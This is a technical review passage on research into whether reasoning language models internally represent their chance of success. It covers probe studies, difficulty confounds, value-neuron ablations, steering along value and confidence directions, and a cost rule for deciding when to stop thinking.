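Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read the hidden state at the last token of a question, before the model had written anything. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. To build their probe, they averaged the hidden states from questions the model got right and, separately, from questions it got wrong. The probe scores a new question by how far its hidden state lies in the direction from the wrong-answer average to the right-answer average.

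They trained the probe on trivia questions and compared it with two alternatives. One was a classifier that used only the text of the question, and the other was the confidence the model stated when asked. These are the ranges of AUC across the six models:

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
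| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On new trivia questions, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so much of what predicts success on them is in the wording of the question. The probe transferred better to most other subjects, which suggests that it had also picked up information about each model's knowledge. But it was close to chance on GSM8K, the only test that required several steps of reasoning. Probes trained on GSM8K did better, so the hidden states contained some information about success on these problems, but in a different direction from the one the trivia probe had learned.

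In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on mathematics and code. They sampled up to 50 answers to each question and trained some of the probes to predict the success rate, which directly estimates $V$ for the question alone. On problems from the AMC, an American school competition, the predictions for Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the measured rates. A predictor based on the question's words reached 0.47, and one based on its length reached 0.27.

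The correlation was lower when the model reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, it fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. A possible explanation is that more of the outcome then depends on what happens during the trace. The labels may also explain part of the drop, because the researchers sampled only five answers per question from this model, and success rates vary less when a model rarely fails.

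These probes are useful even though they cannot track an attempt as it unfolds. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to choose a model from a pool for each MATH question, and matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

### At intermediate answers

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and carry on. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, cut traces at such words and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash find and grade the answer in each piece. They then trained a small network, often just a linear probe, to predict the grade from the hidden state at the end of the piece. They tested QwQ-32B from Alibaba and five models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. These are the AUCs for one of the five, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, including results on KnowLogic, a set of logic puzzles:

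| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes transferred well between the two easier mathematics sets but poorly from mathematics to logic. Calibration transferred less well than ranking. The MATH probe's predictions differed from the actual share of right answers by an average of 0.03 on MATH and 0.28 on AIME. A fixed threshold such as "stop at 85%" would therefore correspond to a different actual accuracy on harder problems.

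On MATH, when a program ended the trace at the first answer that the probe rated above 0.85, accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for full traces, and the model wrote about 24% fewer tokens. A threshold of 0.9 kept accuracy at 88.6% and saved 19% of tokens. Stopping based on the probe was also more accurate than stopping after a fixed number of answers, at 87.4% compared with about 82.5% for a similar number of tokens.

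Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models do not use this information efficiently, because they keep writing after the probe is confident. The extra text is weak evidence for this. If training never rewarded short traces, a model could use the information in other ways and still write too much. (Developers can also train a stopping rule into the model itself.)

The probe's target, whether the current answer is right, also differs from value. In the counting problem, a perfect probe would give the wrong total of 53 a score of 0, even though the model might still correct it. An ideal stopping rule would compare the chance that the current answer is right with the chance of success after more reasoning, but the probe estimates only the first.

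### In models that reason without words

Huginn-3.5B, an experimental model, does much of its reasoning by passing vectors through the same block of layers many times, 32 by default, before it produces text. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (Du, Dong and Ning, 2025) decodes these vectors for simple arithmetic problems. For (3 × 2) + 1, the most likely digit was 6, the result of the multiplication, after 32 passes and 7 after 64.

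Du and colleagues trained a classifier on the sequence of vectors to predict whether the answer would be right. Its AUC was 0.99 on SVAMP (simple word problems), 0.88 on GSM8K, 0.81 on MBPP (programming tasks), and 0.67 on CommonsenseQA. But the classifier averaged the vectors over every token of the output, so its predictions were partly based on an answer the model had already written. With only the first ten tokens, its AUC on GSM8K fell to 0.74.

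The SVAMP result also shows that a high AUC can be easy to achieve. When sampled repeatedly on 1,000 problems, the model always failed on 454 and always succeeded on 486. A predictor that only recognised which problems the model can solve would therefore have an AUC close to 1.

A better test is whether the classifier can choose among attempts at the same problem, since knowing the problem's difficulty is no help there. The researchers sampled 20 attempts and accepted a randomly drawn one with probability

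$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r$ is the attempt's score and $r_{\max}$ is the highest of the 20. A small $\beta$ makes this almost the same as taking the best-scored attempt, and a larger one reduces the damage from a single overrated attempt. With $\beta = 0.1$, an attempt that scores 0.1 below the best has a 37% chance of acceptance.

| Dataset | Single attempt | Majority vote | Chosen with classifier |
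|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32.6% | 33.3% | 38.5% |
| SVAMP | 51.7% | 51.1% | 53.8% |
| MBPP | 27.8% | 28.8% | 29.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 50.0% | 50.4% | 51.7% |

On SVAMP, a perfect choice among the attempts would have reached only 54.6%. The classifier captured most of the possible gain, so it had found some information about individual attempts. A classifier trained on CommonsenseQA also improved the choice on the mathematics sets, so part of the signal carries over between subjects. The same method worked on ordinary language models when the researchers treated successive layers as reasoning steps. With Llama-3-8B, it raised accuracy on GSM8K to 85.9%, compared with 80.1% for a majority vote. The researchers did not compare the classifier with a trained scorer that reads only the written answer, so it is unclear how much information the hidden states add beyond the text.

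### How far hidden states move

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, used no trained probe. They measured how much the hidden states change from one token to the next:

$$\text{StALT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{l} W_{t,l}\,\lVert h_t^l - h_{t-1}^l \rVert$$

Here $h_t^l$ is the hidden state at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The weights $W_{t,l}$ sum to 1 at each token and are largest for the layers that change the hidden state most. In reasoning models, correct attempts tend to have higher StALT than incorrect ones.

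Correct attempts also tend to be shorter, so the researchers compared StALT with a simple count of tokens. Averaging their AUCs over five reasoning models gives:

| Dataset | StALT | Token count |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| MATH-500 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.64 | 0.66 |

On average, counting tokens predicted success at least as well as StALT did. In a test with Qwen3-4B, StALT still predicted success among traces of similar length, so it contains information beyond length, but the test did not control for question difficulty.

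Another experiment makes it unlikely that StALT measures value. When Furuya and Tanimura fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on solutions to the test problems, its accuracy rose slightly while StALT fell steadily. An estimate of the chance of success should have risen with accuracy. They interpret StALT as a sign of how much the model is reasoning internally, which fits this result better.

### Difficulty and other shortcuts

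Most of these AUCs compare attempts at different questions, so a probe can score well just by detecting which questions are hard. Suppose a model solves an easy question in six of eight attempts and a hard one in two of eight. A predictor based only on which question is being attempted gives every attempt at the easy question the same score, and every attempt at the hard one the same lower score. Of the 64 pairs of a success and a failure, it ranks 36 correctly and 4 wrongly, and the other 24 are ties between attempts at the same question. With ties counted as half, its AUC is 0.75, although it uses no information about the attempts themselves.

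Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as

$$\text{AUC} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of pairs that come from the same question. In the example it is 24/64, or 0.375, and the two AUCs are 0.5 and 0.9. Many studies use only one attempt per question. Then $\lambda$ is zero, and even a very high AUC cannot show that the probe has learned anything about how an attempt is going.

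Bulut tested this on an earlier result from *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025), which reported an AUC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. Bulut rebuilt the experiment with public data that included 256 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems and got an AUC of 0.849. But when the same probe compared attempts within a problem, on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, its AUC was 0.496. The within-problem AUC stayed near chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens. Bulut then trained a new probe with each problem's average hidden state removed, but its within-problem AUC was only 0.556, and most of the signal came from three problems.

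This is strong evidence that early probes mainly detect problem difficulty. It covers only the first 512 tokens, so later hidden states could still contain more information about the attempt. Zhang, Chen and colleagues probed later points and had several answers per trace, but did not report AUC within each problem. Bulut predicts their AUCs would fall substantially if measured that way.

Probes can also use topic and length to predict success. The weak transfer from mathematics to logic suggests that some probes rely on features specific to one subject. An attempt that reaches the token limit usually fails, so a probe that tracks length can predict failure without measuring the quality of the reasoning.

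A probe may also respond to how familiar or settled an answer is. A model's most common answer is often right, which is why majority voting works, so agreement with earlier answers in a trace predicts success. But a probe that relies on this agreement will be wrong when the model repeats a mistake. Bulut cites *PAIR* (2026), which found that when earlier text contained errors, correctness probes tracked the text's coherence more than its correctness.

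The model's confidence in its output is a similar shortcut. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested for it by comparing probes with the models' confidence on the statements they were most confident about. On one dataset of true and false statements, a linear probe outperformed confidence for all fifteen models, so a probe can detect more than confidence, at least for simple facts.

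### Following the chance of success within one attempt

A value estimate should rise and fall as an attempt goes well or badly. In the counting problem, a probe that reads only difficulty would stay at about 0.375 throughout, while a value estimate would drop after the wrong total and rise when the model identifies the double counting. Researchers can tell the two apart by comparing changes in the probe's output with changes in the success rate of sampled continuations, the measure that Xu and colleagues used in their search for value neurons.

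The continuations need enough tokens to finish. With a tight limit, the success rate rises along the trace because less work remains, so a probe that tracks only position would seem to track value. Bulut compared continuing a partial attempt with starting over on the same total number of tokens. Of 178 problem-model pairs, only one showed a jump in success that clearly came from the partial solution.

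In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied failed attempts at hard mathematics problems by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They sampled 8 or 16 continuations from about every second step and measured how often these succeeded. If the success rate dropped to 0.1 or below and never recovered, they treated the attempt as lost from that step on. Other attempts were still recoverable at the end, even though their final answer was wrong.

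A probe trained on final outcomes predicted success with an AUC of 0.81. A classifier using only text features, such as sentence length and the frequency of backtracking, reached 0.77 for the larger model and 0.78 for the smaller one, so the hidden states improved prediction only slightly.

Among failed attempts, the probe also tended to give higher scores to those that had been lost partway through than to those that were still recoverable, the opposite of what a value estimate should do. At the last step of the larger model's traces, it gave at least a 50% chance of success to 81% of the lost attempts but only 47% of the recoverable ones. Controlling for difficulty, length, answer position and initial chance of success left a gap of 12.5 percentage points. One possible explanation is that an attempt that has settled on a wrong answer looks much like one that has settled on a right answer.

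A probe trained on measured success rates weakly reversed this order, giving the lost attempt the lower score in about 60% of pairs. It also differed from the first probe in other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause. Another probe, trained on the success rates of attempts that began with a reasonable chance of success, was less accurate at individual steps than always guessing zero. Zero is a strong guess because many points in failed attempts have a measured success rate of zero, but a usable value function would have to be more accurate.

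No single probe located the step where an attempt was lost more accurately than a rule that always guesses the same relative position. That step usually came about 70% to 75% of the way through the attempt. The average of five probes did beat the rule under one of two training settings, so the hidden states probably contain some information about the step.

These failures do not rule out a value estimate in the hidden states. Eight continuations give only a rough success rate, so the right step would be hard to identify even with a perfect probe. In about half of the traces, the researchers also took the hidden state for the final step from an earlier point in the text. *ChainSearch* (2026) uses a more controlled setup, with small models trained from scratch on an artificial search task. A single trace in this task can leave the right path and return to it several times, so researchers can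 check whether a probe's output follows each change.

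## Interventions: does the model act on its own estimates?

A hidden state can contain information that the model never uses, so researchers also change the hidden state and see how the model's behaviour changes. This gives stronger evidence than only reading the hidden state, because the question and the text so far stay the same.

### Changing a hidden state

There are two common kinds of intervention. Ablation removes information, usually by setting some of the numbers in the hidden state to zero. (Researchers often call each of these numbers a neuron.) Steering pushes the whole hidden state in a chosen direction:

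$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is a unit vector and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. The direction is usually the difference between the average hidden states of two contrasting sets of examples, such as confident and unconfident answers.

Suppose a direction encodes a model's estimate of how well it is doing on the counting problem. If the model acts on this estimate, lowering it just after the correct total, 47, should make the model check its work again, and raising it just after the wrong total, 53, should make the model accept 53. In both cases the model should still be able to add.

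Any large change to a model's hidden state can change what it writes, so an experiment that adds a value vector needs control vectors of the same size. The usual control is a random direction, but this is a weak test. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the cosine between a random direction and any particular one is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so adding a random vector barely affects anything specific that the model uses. A direction with a different known meaning is a stronger control. It also helps to test both adding and subtracting the value vector, because general damage to the model's computation is unlikely to reverse its effect when the sign changes.

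### Value neurons

Xu and colleagues looked for individual neurons that represent value. They trained a small two-layer probe to predict value from the hidden state at one layer by minimizing its TD errors. They then ranked the neurons by the size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones from its input. The probe's AUC hardly changed even when its input included less than 1% of the neurons, and the researchers called these remaining neurons value neurons.

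These neurons predicted success only moderately well at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Their AUC, averaged over four small models and two benchmarks, was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. For the smallest model, question length was the better predictor on both benchmarks. The researchers also used the pruning level that gave the value neurons their best AUC, which may explain part of the difference.

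The intervention had a much larger effect. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning, the researchers zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer (about 36 of 3,584). For comparison, they zeroed the same share of neurons chosen by other methods, including Wanda, a standard way to find the most important parts of a network, and the same kind of probe trained to predict the next token instead of the reward. Before any change, the model scored 75.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

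| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Next-token neurons | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

The researchers then checked whether the damage was specific to reasoning. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy by 40.2 points on GSM8K and by 16.0 points on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. On tests of factual recall, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on PopQA and fell by 3.0 points on EntityQuestions.

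### Why the fall in accuracy is ambiguous

These results show that the model depends on the selected neurons, but not why. Suppose a neuron also serves another function, and its activation averages 40, rising to 42 in promising attempts and falling to 38 in poor ones. The information about success is in the deviation of 2 from the average, but zeroing the neuron changes its activation by about 40. Later layers have never received such an input and may fail for reasons unrelated to value. Replacing the activation with its average of 40 would remove the same information with much less disturbance.

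Xu and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Their probe reads the raw activations, so it may favour such neurons. When they tested known examples in layer 2, zeroing "massive activations" raised MATH500 accuracy by 0.8 points, and zeroing "rogue dimensions", which dominate comparisons between hidden states, lowered it by 9.4 points. Both effects are far smaller than the 38.2-point drop from zeroing value neurons. This makes large activations a less likely explanation, but they still list them as a possible confound. They also warn that a probe trained on different rollouts might select different neurons.

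The factual-recall test does not rule out damage unrelated to value, because such damage could ruin long solutions while barely affecting short factual answers. If an intervention gave each token a 0.2% chance of derailing the text, a five-token answer would stay intact 99% of the time and a 500-token solution only 37% of the time. The researchers also ran this test only in layer 2, not in layer 5, where accuracy fell almost to zero.

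An accuracy of 1.2% is a reason to doubt that the intervention removed only the model's sense of progress. If it had, the model could still add, substitute and simplify, so it should still solve many easy problems. It would probably stop too early, check too much or stay with a bad method. We would learn more about value by measuring those behaviours than by measuring accuracy.

The positions of the value neurons are fairly stable across training. At the 1% level, the base model and the version used in the intervention share about 44% of their value neurons, compared with 1% by chance. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that value-related representations exist before reinforcement learning. But neurons with large activations would probably also stay in the same places, so the overlap could also mean that the value neurons are just neurons with large activations.

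Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson for an independent replication whose plan she registered in advance, but their paper does not give its results.

### Dopamine neurons

Xu and colleagues use the name "dopamine neurons" for neurons that predict temporal-difference (TD) errors in a reasoning trace, after the neurons in animals that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. They measured each paragraph's TD error by sampling continuations, and trained a second probe on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. In the examples they plot, the activation of one neuron in layer 5 peaked at key steps and dipped at errors.

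The predictions correlated only weakly with the measured TD errors. Across all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, the mean rank correlation was 0.28, and it fell to 0.15 when the researchers included changes as small as 0.1. Most steps change the chance of success very little, so a model relying on these neurons would often have to act on a weak signal.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) earlier reported TD learning inside Llama 3 70B while it worked on reinforcement learning problems in its prompt. That setting is easier than a mathematics problem, where the model must judge a step without any reward to learn from, because the prompt can show the model the rewards of earlier choices.

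The researchers also used the dopamine probe to guide a search. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates for the next one, and a program kept the one with the highest score. These are the average accuracies of three models on MATH500:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always the most likely token | 61.3% |
| Majority vote | 65.0% |
| Random choice among the candidates | 66.1% |
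| Model's own estimate that a candidate is right | 67.3% |
| Dopamine neurons | 72.3% |

The five-point lead is promising, but the test may have been noisy. Majority voting normally helps, yet for one model it scored 64.8%, below the 69.6% from always taking the most likely token. The probe, trained on MATH500, also helped on GSM8K, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 94.4% with its guidance and 90.7% with a random choice.

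A program made every choice in this search. The study comes closest to testing whether the model itself uses the signal with an ablation in a 14-billion-parameter model. Zeroing the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers shifted the peaks and troughs of the layer-5 neuron, while zeroing a random 20% changed them little. The researchers interpret this as a connection between the two groups, but a large disturbance in any set of important neurons could have the same effect.

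### Steering along a value axis

Steering experiments test behaviour more directly, because steering in one direction should make the model backtrack more and steering in the other should make it backtrack less. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) ran such a test on Qwen3-8B.

The researchers found this direction using a guessing game. In 300 synthetic conversations, a player rewrote paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and received +1 or −1 after each attempt. After the player discovered the rule, they took the next paragraph and subtracted the average hidden state before the dash from the average after it. The resulting direction separated the two kinds of text with an AUC above 0.95 for 25 new rules.

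On AIME problems, the hidden state's position along the axis dropped sharply just before the model wrote a phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually". Steering every token of new attempts towards low value made backtracking more common, and steering towards high value made it rarer. High-value steering also made the model answer "yes" more often when asked whether a partial solution would turn out correct, but less often when asked whether the solution was incorrect, so the axis does not simply promote the word "yes".

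In another test, the researchers increased the value axis on one option in a user-written list, but the model did not choose that option more often. A different direction, built by comparing paragraphs before and after the first positive feedback, raised the option's share of choices from 37.7% to 44.1%. The value axis therefore seems to affect how the model continues its own text, not its general preferences.

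It is less clear that the axis represents $V$. In the paragraphs used to build it, the player had already stated the correct rule before writing the dash. Its chance of success was therefore already high, and the dash showed that the player had completed a requirement more than that its chance had risen. The researchers did not compare the axis with success rates from sampled continuations, and they note that their method may have captured features specific to the game. The steering experiments also did not include a random direction of the same size as a control, although steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, which makes it unlikely that steering simply damaged the model.

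A training experiment shows that the signal can be wrong and still affect behaviour. The researchers used DPO to train 50 versions of the model to pick a particular word from a list. The preferred word ranked highest on the axis in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% afterwards. They then asked 20 of these versions to use their preferred word when naming functions and variables in code. The programs had fewer comments and type hints, as they did after high-value steering, while control words had little effect. Naming a variable "grapefruit" doesn't make a program more likely to work, so the model seemed more confident for a reason unrelated to its chance of success.

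### Stated confidence and backtracking

In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tested three larger models, each with 32 billion parameters, focusing on points where a model proposes an answer and could plausibly stop. In 84% to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it stated that answer about five to nine times on average.

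After each proposal, the researchers added a sentence asking for the model's confidence from 0 to 9. They subtracted the average hidden state at low-confidence proposals from the average at high-confidence ones to get a confidence direction. For comparison, they built a commitment direction from the difference between final and earlier proposals. They shifted the hidden state both ways along each direction and measured the model's stated confidence and the probability that the next token was a backtracking word.

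| Model and direction | Backtracking probability, pushed down / up | Stated confidence, pushed down / up |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, confidence | +0.36 / −0.22 | −3.5 / +1.2 |
| Olmo 3, commitment | +0.26 / −0.30 | −0.5 / +0.6 |
| Qwen 3, confidence | +0.42 / −0.22 | −3.3 / +1.0 |
| Qwen 3, commitment | +0.40 / −0.24 | −0.6 / +0.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, confidence | +0.40 / −0.34 | −5.2 / +0.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, commitment | +0.43 / −0.38 | −0.3 / +0.3 |

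The confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as the commitment direction, which was built for that purpose. But the commitment direction changed stated confidence much less than the confidence direction did. This difference would be expected if confidence influences the choice to backtrack and the commitment direction acts more directly on that choice. It would be hard to explain if both directions only made words like "Wait" more or less likely.

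When steering was applied continuously from one of the earlier proposals, raising the model's confidence removed an average of 4.2 later proposals and about 1,300 tokens, while lowering it added up to 4.75 proposals and about 2,500 tokens. Accuracy changed little, probably because most of the extra proposals repeat the same answer.

This is good evidence that an internal quantity related to confidence can cause a model to check its work. It is weaker evidence of how models normally decide when to stop. Within a trace, the rank correlation between stated confidence and stopping was only 0.22, out of a possible maximum of about 0.57, so other factors probably matter too.

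Confidence in the current answer also differs from value. Low confidence is a reason to check the answer, but a low $V$ may mean that more reasoning won't help. A full test would have to change the two estimates separately.

### Other causes of backtracking

An earlier study, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), suggests that backtracking in reasoning models comes partly from representations already present in the base model. Ward, Lin and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with the reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from it. They ran both models on the same reasoning traces and averaged each model's hidden states 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking event, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. They then subtracted the overall average to get a steering direction for each model.

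The base model's direction made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, and its effect was almost as strong as that of the reasoning model's own direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. But neither direction made the base model backtrack. Reasoning training apparently connected a representation the base model already had to a new behaviour.

Ward and colleagues used stricter controls than a random vector. Directions built from deductive steps and from the setup of a problem had much less effect, as did amplifying the existing hidden state. But random noise increased the use of "Wait", and the text stayed coherent. Some of the backtracking in other steering experiments could therefore be a response to any disturbance of the hidden state. That would not explain why steering in the opposite direction reduces backtracking.

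The direction does not directly make words such as "wait" more likely, so it probably represents something more abstract. It is unlikely to be a complete estimate of progress, because it is active in many parts of a trace, including some where the model does not backtrack, and is sometimes inactive when the model does. Ward and colleagues suggest that several such signals combine to trigger backtracking.

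One of those signals may be a broad sense of whether things are going well or badly. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, trained language models in a maze with rewards and punishments, and built vectors from the rewarded and punished trajectories. On unrelated tasks, steering models with the punishment vector led to excessive backtracking, but also to refusals, uncertainty and negative statements about themselves. The reward vector had roughly the opposite effect. The same effects appeared in models that had never trained in the maze, so reinforcement learning had not created the axis.

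The range of these effects makes it harder to tell why the model backtracks. It could backtrack because it estimates a low chance of success, or because a generally negative state makes doubtful language more likely. The second explanation would not require the model to estimate what will happen if it continues.

These experiments show that lowering a value-like or confidence-like signal can make a model backtrack. However, no published test appears to have taken a direction that matches success rates from sampled continuations, reduced the model's activation along it at a fixed point in a trace, and shown that this makes the model backtrack. Such a test would also need to check whether the size of the reduction predicts the size of the change in behaviour.

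### Correctness directions in a task with known dead ends

Artificial tasks make that kind of check easier, because researchers can calculate whether a partial attempt can still succeed. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChainSearch for this purpose. The model receives six numbers and a target, and combines them using the four arithmetic operations until it reaches the target. When it abandons a line of search, it writes a special BACK token and restores an earlier state.

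In a smaller version, suppose the numbers are 2, 3 and 5 and the target is 16. Adding 3 and 5 leaves 2 and 8, which can still make 16. Adding 2 and 3 leaves 5 and 5, which cannot, so the model has to go back. Nwadike and colleagues label every state as reachable or unreachable in this way. (One of their examples seems to be mislabelled. They describe 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 as a dead end for the target 425, but 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) = 425. Errors like this in the dataset would make the labels less exact than intended.)

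Researchers trained a 3-million-parameter model on traces from a search algorithm. Linear probes on its hidden states could predict whether the final answer would be right, with an AUC that was above chance early in the trace and reached about 0.94 by the end. The researchers then built steering directions in three ways: from the probes' weights, from the difference between average hidden states, and by directly optimising a vector to make correct final answers more likely.

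None of these directions reliably improved the model's answers. The main comparison steered different numbers of attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between tokens). At best, steering with the difference of averages corrected 5 of 256 answers and spoiled 4 others, and steering with the optimised vector corrected 5 and spoiled 3. Steering all 22 available heads with the probe's direction corrected 3 and spoiled 7. Steering rarely changed whether the next state was reachable, and repeated steering mainly spoiled more answers.

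This null result is weak evidence against an internal value estimate. If the model had one and used it to decide when to go back, raising the estimate in a dead end would make the model stay there, and lowering it on a good path would make the model leave. Neither would help it find the right sum. How often the model writes BACK when the state is still reachable is a more relevant measurement. Steering changed the use of BACK and the length of the traces, but not in a consistent pattern.

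The model may also not have needed a value estimate, because it learned by imitating a search algorithm's traces. It could learn when that algorithm tends to backtrack without estimating its own chance of success. Training the same model further with reinforcement learning on its own attempts would better test whether rewards create such an estimate. Even so, the experiment shows that a direction can predict success very accurately and still be a poor way to improve the model's success rate.

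### Reasoning without words

Some models reason by passing vectors from one step to the next instead of writing tokens. Coconut (Hao et al., 2024) trains a model to do this. A vector could in principle represent several possible continuations at once.

*Beyond Imitation* (Zheng and Lee, 2026) describes the training, which starts with written solutions and replaces their steps with vectors in stages. In stage $k$, the model produces a fixed number of vectors in place of each of the first $k$ written steps. Training then improves the model's predictions of the remaining steps and the answer, without specifying what the vectors should contain.

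Hao and colleagues interpret the vectors as a search over several possible steps at once. In their view, the model's probabilities for the possible next steps serve as an implicit value function, with more promising steps getting higher probabilities. This interpretation is plausible, but a policy also assigns high probabilities to steps it has learned to take. As with the soft-optimal identity, such probabilities can rank the options without giving the chance of success.

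Zheng and Lee point out that training teaches the model to imitate only one solution even though a question often has several correct ones, and that this may limit its ability to plan. Adding random noise to the vectors and training with GRPO improved Coconut's accuracy significantly. This suggests that exploring other routes helps, though the experiment did not test for a value estimate.

In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) observed something like a search in Huginn, a model that passes vectors repeatedly through the same layers. Huginn was trained to answer after different numbers of passes, so researchers can decode its preferred answer after each one. Cui and Ye gave it 260 four-option multiple-choice questions and tracked the probability of each option over 30 passes.

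The probabilities typically started almost even. One option then took the lead, often a wrong one close in meaning to the question. When asked what starfish are if they are not fish, the model first favoured "fish" and later switched to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a change as backtracking if one option led for at least three passes, a different one later led for at least three, and that later option was the final answer.

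The model backtracked in 32% of cases. In 72% of those, it abandoned the wrong answer most similar in meaning to the question. After backtracking, its new answer was correct 52% of the time. Cui and Ye report 34% higher accuracy for cases with backtracking, which implies about 39% for the rest if the difference is relative. This doesn't show that backtracking caused the higher accuracy, because the questions in the two groups may differ.

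The researchers also varied the answer options, which changed how much computation the model did before settling. With plausible wrong answers, its probabilities took 54% more passes to settle than with obviously unrelated ones. With no correct option, the probabilities stayed spread out for all 30 passes.

These experiments changed the question, not the hidden state, so they do not show what caused the model to switch. The model may have acted on a value estimate. A simpler possibility is that the early passes respond to similarity in meaning and the later ones bring in more knowledge, so the leading answer changes without the model judging its progress. To distinguish the two, researchers could lower only the supposed estimate of success in the hidden state after "fish" becomes the leading answer, and see whether the model switches sooner.

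### Plans in a Sokoban network

The clearest comparison comes from a much smaller system, a network that learned to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning without being given the rules for looking ahead. Bush and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read from this network, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later step there or push a box from there, and in which direction. Together these predictions formed a route that the researchers could compare with the agent's later moves.

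The researchers then wrote parts of a different route into the hidden state, and the agent tended to follow it. This is more convincing than a fall in accuracy, because simply damaging the hidden state would be unlikely to send the agent along the route they had chosen. The network also played better when it had extra time to compute before moving, as one would expect if it used that time to improve its plan.

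Language models are harder to test this way because a reasoning model can continue a solution in countless ways, while a Sokoban plan consists of specific moves on a small board. The Sokoban result also shows only that reinforcement learning can produce a network that represents future actions and acts on them. A network can do that without storing a value, meaning a separate estimate of how likely the plan is to succeed.

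## Training models to predict and use their own chance of success

The steering experiments looked for an estimate that a model had acquired as a by-product of its training. Developers can also deliberately train a model to predict whether its attempts will succeed. The prediction is useful only if it informs a decision, which for a reasoning model is usually whether to keep thinking, answer now or start again. In most published systems, a separate program makes that decision, and the way the model reasons doesn't change.

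### When more thinking is worth its cost

Let $p_0$ be the chance that the answer is right if the model answers now, $p_1$ the expected chance after another stretch of thinking, and $c$ the cost of that stretch in the same units as the reward. The model should continue if

$$p_1 - p_0 > c$$

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering correctly now, and more thinking would raise it to 74%. If the user would give up five percentage points of accuracy to avoid the extra computation, the model should answer now, because more thinking would add only four. If the user would give up only three, the model should keep thinking.

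Looking one stretch ahead can stop a model too early. If a second stretch would raise the chance to 0.85, the two together gain 0.15 for a cost of 0.10, and the model should keep going. The fuller rule compares answering now with the best plan available:

$$\max_{k \ge 1}\,(p_k - kc) > p_0$$

Whether to think more depends only on the difference between the estimated chances of success with and without more thinking, so a predictor that overestimates both by 0.1 still leads to the right choice. But the difference is often small. Distinguishing a gain of 0.04 from one of 0.05 by sampling would take about 16,000 attempts with more thinking and 16,000 without, to reduce the standard error of the gain to 0.005. More thinking can also raise the average chance of success while lowering it on some questions. If it corrects 18% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones, the average rises from 0.70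 to 0.74.

The probe that Zhang, Chen and colleagues used for early stopping estimates only $p_0$.

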